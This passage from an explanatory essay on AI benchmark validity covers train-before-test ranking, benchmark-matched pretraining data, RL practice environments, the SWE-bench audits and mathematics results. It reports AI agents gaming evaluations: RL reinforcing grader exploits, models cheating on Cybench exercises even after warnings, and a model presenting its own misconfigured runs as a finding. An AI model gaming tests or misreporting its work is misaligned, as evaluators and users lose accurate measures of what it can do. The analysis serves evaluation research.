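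The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The older models caught up after training on 600,000 mathematics problems, but that much practice may well teach a model mathematics. If so, the newer models really were better at it, and the experiment gave the older ones the same ability. The experiment shows that the newer models led because of what they had practised, but not whether they were better at mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task also affects comparisons on five more benchmarks, including the hard competition problems of MATH Level 5. That doesn't settle the question, because practice could have taught the models real mathematics in the case of MATH Level 5 too.

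Equal practice also reduced the apparent progress from newer models. The researchers plotted the best score at each level of computation, with and without the newer models. After equal practice, the area between the two curves was only a sixth as large. Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models also depended on practice. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² training operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, about a seventeenth as many.

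### Equal practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that evaluators should give every model the same practice before the test, rather than keep trying to detect or forbid practice, because they expect those efforts to fail. They draw this lesson from the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare.

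Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models, and compared the rankings from every pair of benchmarks using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The measure of agreement is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for two unrelated ones. Its average was 0.52 without extra training and 0.76 when models received equal extra training. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically disagreed about which of two models was better 24% of the time without the training and 12% with it. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55, only slightly above average, to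 0.84.

Much of the apparent difference in what the models were good at therefore came from how they had been prepared. After equal practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The wide range of model sizes probably made the rankings agree more, since the largest model had 14 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest. That range can't explain why agreement improved after practice, because the same models were tested both times. But rankings of today's leading models, which are much closer together, might still disagree.

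Testing models after equal practice measures their potential, which matters to a company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes. A customer who will use the model as it comes should care more about the ordinary score, because a skill the model could acquire with a week's training isn't useful to them today.

Giving every model the same tuning before the test might also change what developers do. Chen and colleagues proved that current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium, which means that some developer could always do better by changing only its own preparation. When every model gets the same tuning, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in that equilibrium the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

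The earlier example of the developer with ten units of effort suggests why. That developer spent four units on preparing for the test and six on general skill. If the benchmark's organisers give every model those first four units of preparation, further preparation raises the score by less than the same effort spent on skill. The developer will then put all ten units into skill, and ability will rise by 10 points instead of 6.

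Organisers can do this only with models they can train. The leading companies keep their models' weights secret, so organisers would need their cooperation. Many benchmarks also have no practice questions, although the variant in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* does not need them.

### Training data that match a benchmark

Long before a model practises any exam questions, its developers decide which web pages it will learn from. They often try several ways of selecting pages and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple aimed at the benchmarks directly and trained more than 500 models to see what would happen. Their method has four steps:

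1. Convert the benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
2. Score each document by how well it matches the benchmark question it most resembles.
3. Train a small program to predict these scores, and run it on the whole collection.
4. Keep the top 10% of the text and train a model on it.

They used this method to aim at ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and separately at 39 others. They then compared the results with those of a widely used general filter. These are the average scores of models with 7 billion parameters:

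| Selection of training data | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Matched to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Across the experiments, models trained on data matched to the ten benchmarks needed about half as much computation to reach the same score on them as models trained with the general filter. The researchers had matched documents to the benchmarks' training questions, and using the test questions instead made almost no difference (62.4 and 62.3 in a smaller experiment), so leaked answers do not explain the gain. The models had learned to answer new questions of the same types. But on the other 39 benchmarks they did 2.1 points worse than models with the general filter. A buyer who relied on the ten standard benchmarks would have chosen the worst of these three models for the other 39. The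 paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which fits because the ranking had become misleading even though the gain on the ten was real.

Matching training data to a single benchmark had more extreme effects. A model trained on data matched to WinoGrande scored 72.2% on that benchmark and did very well on Lambada, another test of language. But it scored only 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model of the same size trained on data matched to MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU.

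Aiming at the 39 benchmarks also raised scores on the ten that the researchers had not aimed at, and the variety of the 39 seems to have been the reason. When the researchers added benchmarks one at a time, the first five made little difference to scores on the ten, but after that each addition tended to help. This supports the argument for judging models on many different tests. However, the general filter did almost as well, so the results are not strong evidence that benchmarks are an especially good guide to choosing data. That filter was not entirely independent of benchmarks, because its creators had chosen it by testing many candidates against them.

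### Practice environments

Agents learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. An environment consists of the task, the tools the model may use and the program that grades the result. A benchmark such as Terminal-Bench has the same parts, so developers can build practice environments that closely resemble it.

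In one common version of reinforcement learning, each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training depends on the difference from the average:

strength of reinforcement = reward − average reward

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. Suppose the model fixed the bug in one passing attempt and exploited a mistake in the grader in the other. Both get +0.75, because the calculation uses only the grader's pass-or-fail result. A model can therefore become better at both programming and exploiting graders in the same training run.

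Companies now buy environments from specialists. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that start-ups such as Mechanize were building them for AI developers. It also cited a report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Researchers also publish their own. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses 1,535 practice tasks for agents that work on the command line.

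Practice tasks can be contaminated like any other training data. Nvidia found descriptions of Terminal-Bench tasks among its own practice tasks, nearly word for word but with different file locations. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a check that compares practice tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, by both wording and meaning. The check compares task descriptions but not answers or private scoring rules, so it would miss a practice task that had a different description but taught the model how a benchmark's grader works.

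Some models appear to have learned such rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go, though the hidden tests check this. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had Kimi-K3.1-Pro list the instructions it had received, the list included all four ranges from the hidden tests. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in such lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the earlier Kimi-K3. When the models were working on the tasks, the judge found apparent hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and one of 63 for Kimi-K3.

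Some of these could be good guesses. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, and a more capable model should be better at guessing what a test will check. But the paper also cites an experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule. A model that was only guessing should have followed the new instruction.

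### Passing without solving the task

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often agents pass a test improperly. He ran 22 models on 23 exercises from the security benchmark Cybench, in which an agent has to find a hidden code by exploiting a weakness in a program. An AI judge and an automatic check examined every record, and a human reviewer resolved the remaining disagreements. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so

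honest pass rate = 41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

Cheating here means any attempt to obtain the answer without solving the exercise, which is broader than exploiting a faulty grader. The word may be harsh, since nobody had told the models not to do this in this part of the experiment. But passes obtained this way don't show skill in computer security, and they inflated some models' results far more than others', by up to a factor of five. An earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. The rate probably depends a good deal on which tools the agents have.

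The models tried to cheat, successfully or not, in 33.0% of runs when they had no instruction about cheating. A strict prohibition, with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced this to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed at least one exercise by cheating, and four cheated more after being warned.

Those models date from July 2026 or earlier. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating makes scores more informative even if the models have not become more skilled. If the models in Kouremetis's test had not tried to cheat and had solved the same exercises as before, their average score would have equaled their honest pass rate of 26.1%.

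### Practice that builds a skill

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that researchers may be taking inspiration from evaluations when they choose what a model should practise, because they want it to score well at release. He said the real reward hackers are the human researchers who focus too much on evaluations. He offered this focus as one possible explanation for why models do so well on tests and then make basic mistakes in ordinary use.

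Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks today's models are more like the first. The comparison is plausible, but it depends on the second student having practised so little. The first student's practice probably made her a better programmer, but her competition results exaggerate how good she will be at other work.

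A developer can train a model on questions similar to a benchmark's without gaming the benchmark. Pilots train in simulators much like the ones they are tested in, and this makes passengers safer. The better evidence of gaming is how much of the improvement disappears when the task changes. In the Arena experiment, training on visitors' questions more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions but did not improve its academic knowledge. On MMLU, newer models had an advantage when the questions came with lettered options, but it disappeared when the options were removed.

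Coding agents have kept more of their gains. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which seemed to have learned some of Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, kept about four-fifths of its original success rate on the modified tasks in MaxxBench, and so did DeepSeek's model. Both models can evidently fix programs they have not seen in exactly that form, so they have learned more than the answers from their practice. But the modified tasks are still programming exercises with automatic tests, so they can't show whether the skill extends to designing a new program or reviewing a colleague's code.

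## How a benchmark is retired and replaced: the case of SWE-bench

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of programming tasks with automatic tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023), and the best model they tried solved 1.96% of the tasks. By April 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up version that OpenAI had helped to make had reached 93.9%. OpenAI had already stopped using that version by then.

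### From a bug report to a score

Each SWE-bench task comes from the history of one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a developer changed the code and added tests to check the change. The model gets the user's report and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write its own change without seeing the tests. The model's change counts as correct if it passes both the tests that failed before the developer's change and passed after it, and the tests that passed both times, which check that nothing else has broken.

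Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with suitable tests and ran without errors. They automated most of the sorting, so they expected that they could keep adding new tasks and test models on bugs from after the models were trained.

The weakness of this method is that the original developers wrote their tests to check one particular change. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that the `copy` setting has no effect. The hidden test requires the program to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a nearly impossible task.

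OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, so it had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

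SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of progress in AI coding. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic included scores on it among the headline numbers in their release notes, and the scores also appeared in sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. An engineering director who read "70% on SWE-bench Verified" might conclude that a model could take over 70% of a team's bug fixes.

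The tasks covered only a narrow part of software engineering. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. They estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help.

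### The audit of February 2026

Progress then slowed, with the best score on Verified rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one to determine whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

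The engineers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). That is 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One developer, for example, fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one.

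A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows how such a fault affects scores. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs, and a user asked for these diagrams to show each variable's type when the code specifies it. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The user's request doesn't include the name. A model that adds the feature correctly but calls its function `read_type_hint` will fail because the tests crash before checking any diagrams.

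Suppose two models are equally good programmers, and each would add this feature correctly 90% of the time. The first has seen pylint's later code in training and always uses the right name. The second guesses the name correctly one time in ten. The first will pass 90% of the time and the second 9%, so on this task the score measures familiarity with pylint's history.

OpenAI found signs that this was happening. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

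OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so we know that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how much this raised their scores.

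OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified results in April 2026, when its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 93.9%. If the 82 faulty tasks had really been impossible, no model could have scored more than 83.6%. Mythos Preview passed about 470 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. It may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or memorized them.

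Anthropic checked for memorisation by having another Claude model compare each answer with the original fix, then removed every task on which any of the models in the comparison seemed to have copied. At Anthropic's main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. That lead had been 13 points on Verified, so memorisation probably doesn't explain why the new model beat the old one. The check is weaker evidence for the 93.9% score itself, because it looks mainly for copied code and comments and could miss a model that remembered only the name `get_annotation`.

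### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to avoid these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how people rewrote the task descriptions, listed the requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would use. The tasks are also larger. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified require changing only one or two lines.

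To limit contamination, Scale AI took its 731 public tasks from projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to use the code in their own products. It kept another 858 tasks secret for later checks, and built a further 276 from private code it bought from start-ups. Models did much worse on the start-up tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination could explain part of this gap, but the start-up tasks may also be harder.

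The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a team of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as those in Verified. Others had the opposite fault, tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

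With a score of 80.3%, the leading model passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the second count is right. Without knowing which ones, nobody can tell whether it guessed a hidden requirement, remembered it, or passed with an incomplete fix.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It had a commercial reason to criticize this benchmark, on which its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This doesn't make the audit wrong, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't check them or recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

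Developers no longer share a single standard. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August model report, still includes SWE-bench Pro, though its researchers changed the test environment so that agents couldn't look up the solution in a project's saved history. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports no score on any version of SWE-bench. It instead gives results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode, DeepSWE and a private set of database tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score almost the same on DeepSWE (74.1% and 73.8%), but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1%.

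### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

Even a sound test covers only part of what a software project wants from a change. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each change.

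METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, although their projects had adopted every one. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum score, so an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

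Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and others broke something elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the bug. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. It also favored them somewhat, because the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

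METR also checked whether the gap was growing. Benchmark scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was only 4 points, with a standard error of 12. This is weak evidence that the score has become a less accurate guide to what maintainers would accept.

### What a higher score meant

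Up to about 75%, a higher score on Verified was good evidence of greater programming ability. Most of the tasks that models were learning to solve were sound, and METR's maintainers accepted more changes from later models, though acceptance rose more slowly than the score. A model that scored 60% was clearly a better programmer than one that scored 30%, although passing the tests never meant that a change was ready to use.

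Near the top, a gain of the same number of points was much weaker evidence of better programming. At 80.9%, about 95 tasks remained unsolved, and most of them may have been among the 82 faulty ones. Better programming could add little to the score, so a developer who wanted a higher one had more to gain from making the model familiar with the 12 projects. This is extremal Goodhart, as in the earlier example of the faulty answer key.

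Models kept getting better at programming after high scores on SWE-bench Verified had stopped being meaningful. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 24 on SWE-bench Pro. Those benchmarks have faults too, but faults alone are unlikely to explain such large differences on both. Verified scores rose slowly in late 2025 because the benchmark was running out of sound tasks left to solve, but anyone who looked only at those scores could have concluded that progress in coding was stalling.

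SWE-bench probably contributed to the improvement. Jimenez and colleagues released it with 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects, and Deng and colleagues cite research that used similar tasks for reinforcement learning. But companies also wanted to sell coding assistants, and would have trained models to program even without SWE-bench.

None of this shows Barnesian performativity. The score's accuracy improved most clearly in 2024, when OpenAI removed many of the faulty tasks, but that improvement came from changing the benchmark rather than the models. From 2023 to mid-2025, the evidence is consistent with effective performativity, since models became more capable but there is no sign that using the benchmark made scores match ability more closely. Goodhart's law better describes scores above about 80%.

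### Building tests around current models

The simplest way to make a benchmark hard again is to keep only the tasks that current models fail, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. The disadvantage is that models also fail faulty tasks. If a share *e* of the candidate tasks is impossible and models solve a share *p* of the rest, then after the selection

faulty share = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*))

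If 5% of the candidate tasks are impossible and models solve 80% of the rest, 21% of the tasks they fail are impossible. If they solve 95% of the rest, the share rises to 51%. Selecting the tasks that models fail therefore produces a worse benchmark as models improve, unless its makers check the tasks more carefully. The same effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults among the tasks that o3 failed.

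In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tries to prevent this by testing the graders. Engineers wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, and Pigott selected them for difficulty against current models. For each task, the grader must give the reference solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For nearly half of the tasks, it must also correctly classify extra sample answers, including correct alternatives, lazy fixes and attempts to trick it. A correct alternative with a different function name would have exposed the fault in the pylint task. The best of the seven models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%.

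This kind of checking takes a lot of expert time, so purpose-built benchmarks tend to be small. OpenAI nevertheless recommends that experienced developers write tasks specifically for testing models, because bug reports and tests from open-source projects were not designed for that purpose. The SWE-bench team has also moved away from bug reports. In its ProgramBench, released in May 2026, models have to write whole programs from scratch.

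A second approach is to keep the tasks or the code private. Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks and withheld the other 76. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark based entirely on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best model solved 38.8%, but with only ten tasks, the standard error could be as high as 15 points, even if each model attempts them many times.

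Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone can download it, while outsiders have to trust Scale AI about the 858 secret tasks. They also have to trust whoever holds a secret test to treat all developers equally, which was the problem with OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. These concerns are greatest when a company tests its own product. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing what was in it or testing any competitor's model.

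Replacing the tasks regularly avoids some of this, because old ones can become public. Jimenez and colleagues planned to do this in 2023, but the 500 tasks in Verified stayed the same. One reason was the work involved. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) explains that SWE-bench required a great deal of manual work to collect tasks and get old software running, while newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use AI agents for this.

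Changing a benchmark's questions can change the results dramatically. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known security weaknesses. OpenAI worried that models had already seen those weaknesses, so it built another version from weaknesses discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new weaknesses may have been harder to exploit, so these drops can't be used to measure contamination. But the new version can register further progress, which the old one can't because Astra already has a perfect score on it.

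When a benchmark is updated, its new scores can't be compared with its old ones. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 92.1% when Anthropic used corrected tasks and allowed more time. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on version 3.0, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and 52.6% on version 4.0, according to OpenAI. A reader who put these figures on one graph would wrongly conclude that programming ability had collapsed and then partly recovered. Testing the same few models on both versions would show how the scores relate, but it costs money, and companies withdraw old models. Scores can also become incomparable when the questions stay the same. When Epoch AI upgraded the software it used to run SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly, and Epoch had to retest the most important models.

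Ganhotra proposes a rule that could apply to all of these designs, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish the problems reviewers had found in the benchmark, the unstated requirements its tests assume, and the steps its makers had taken to prevent leaks. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The engineering director could then see how much of the 70% came from sound tasks.

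Publishing an audit trail can reveal answers, because the trail lists requirements that the tasks don't state. If OpenAI had published the name `get_annotation` while developers were still competing on Verified, later models could have learned it in training. A benchmark's makers could publish full details for a sample of tasks immediately and for the rest when they retire the benchmark. Until then, readers would have to assume that the unpublished tasks are as sound as the published ones.

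## Whether ability outside the tests rose with the scores

An audit can show that a benchmark's tasks are sound, but not that a model that passes them can do anything else. To learn that, researchers have to compare benchmark scores with results on work outside the benchmark. In mathematics, both rose together, but in professional work, models with near-perfect scores on some benchmarks still fall short of what an employer expects.

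### From FrontierMath to open problems

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had revised the problems in the meantime, but that can't plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

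An OpenAI model's FrontierMath score alone leaves some doubt about its ability outside the test. OpenAI had access to most of the original problems, which may have prepared its models unusually well for this kind of question. FrontierMath also checks only final answers, not proofs.

Unsolved problems are a better check because they have no answer key to leak. GPT-6 Astra had helped solve some long-open problems before OpenAI released it. In the same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s.

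VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, then

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

In a larger grid, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of products that take one number from each row and each column, except that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no shortcut in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size.

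A proof of this kind has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, which is a very different task from calculating a number that matches an answer key. Both proofs also have versions that the program Lean can check step by step, so they don't depend on a grader's opinion. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the theorem the most important result of the year in his field so far. The proofs are strong evidence that models' mathematical ability transfers well beyond the format of the test.

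The proofs are weaker evidence of how often models succeed. A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes, whereas a company that tries 500 open problems and solves five will announce the five. It can also use an unreleased model, and far more computing power on a famous problem than on a benchmark question. The proofs therefore show what the best systems can achieve, but a customer can't use them to estimate the chance of getting a different problem solved.

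The scores and proofs also don't show that FrontierMath became a more accurate measure. Scores correctly indicated that models were far from solving such problems reliably in July 2025, when the score was 5%, and that they had become very good at it by September 2026, when it was 97.6%. Accuracy would have improved if, for example, models with similar scores had once differed widely in their ability to write proofs and later differed only a little, but neither the scores nor the proofs can show whether this happened. Tier 4, like MNIST, can no longer separate the best models.

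### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

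This is Goodhart's law applied to mathematics as a whole. Until recently nobody could solve a famous problem without developing new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign of insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it, until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. If AI systems produce solutions much faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will no longer indicate how much mathematicians understand. The declaration criticizes companies for already rushing to announce results without a proper account of the new methods or of the earlier work they used.

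The signatories also worry about students. A supervisor often suggests a problem mainly for the skills a student will gain by working on it. If a model solves the problem in an afternoon, the theorem is equally true, but the student misses the training that a year's work on it would have provided.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, even for people outside mathematics who might be content with correct answers. Without crucial understanding, Cohn says, they can't work out what they need to know. For example, an engineer might ask whether an equation always has a solution, when the design depends on how much the solution changes if a measurement is slightly wrong. A correct "yes" wouldn't help, and the engineer might not realise there was a better question to ask.

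The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, but not everyone was persuaded. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who also wrote the paper on rigor in AI, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of the last century, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so Nguyen sees no reason they shouldn't build on proofs that a machine has written and checked.

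Doğan agrees with the signatories that understanding is what matters, but he points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publications and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a fair criticism of universities, and it makes the signatories' diagnosis more convincing. Solved problems were already a target before AI companies took an interest in them, and the companies have made it much easier to meet that target without serving its purpose.

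Both sides accept that models can find solutions, but they disagree about what a solution is worth. Under the test that separates performativity from Goodhart's law, ability has risen and its usefulness is in question. A benchmark of hard problems can accurately measure problem-solving even if mathematicians learn little from the models that do well on it. It would be misleading only if somebody presented the score as a measure of progress in mathematics.

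Open problems may also become a less independent check on models. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes companies racing to solve the most famous ones to show what their models can do. Epoch AI now lists a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Nobody can memorise the answer to an unsolved problem, but a company can choose problems that suit its system. Readers may then overestimate how well the system would do on other open problems.

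### Models at work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's ordinary work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a method of choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the tests as models improve. In the first trial, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job, and the AI failed every task.

The October 2026 round was larger, with 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

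*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models by the share of requirements they met, using the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. At 100%, Epoch AI would be happy to hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. If a model meets 13 of a report's 20 requirements, somebody still has to find and correct the seven faults.

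A single fault can also spoil otherwise competent work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's house style. The leading models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement.

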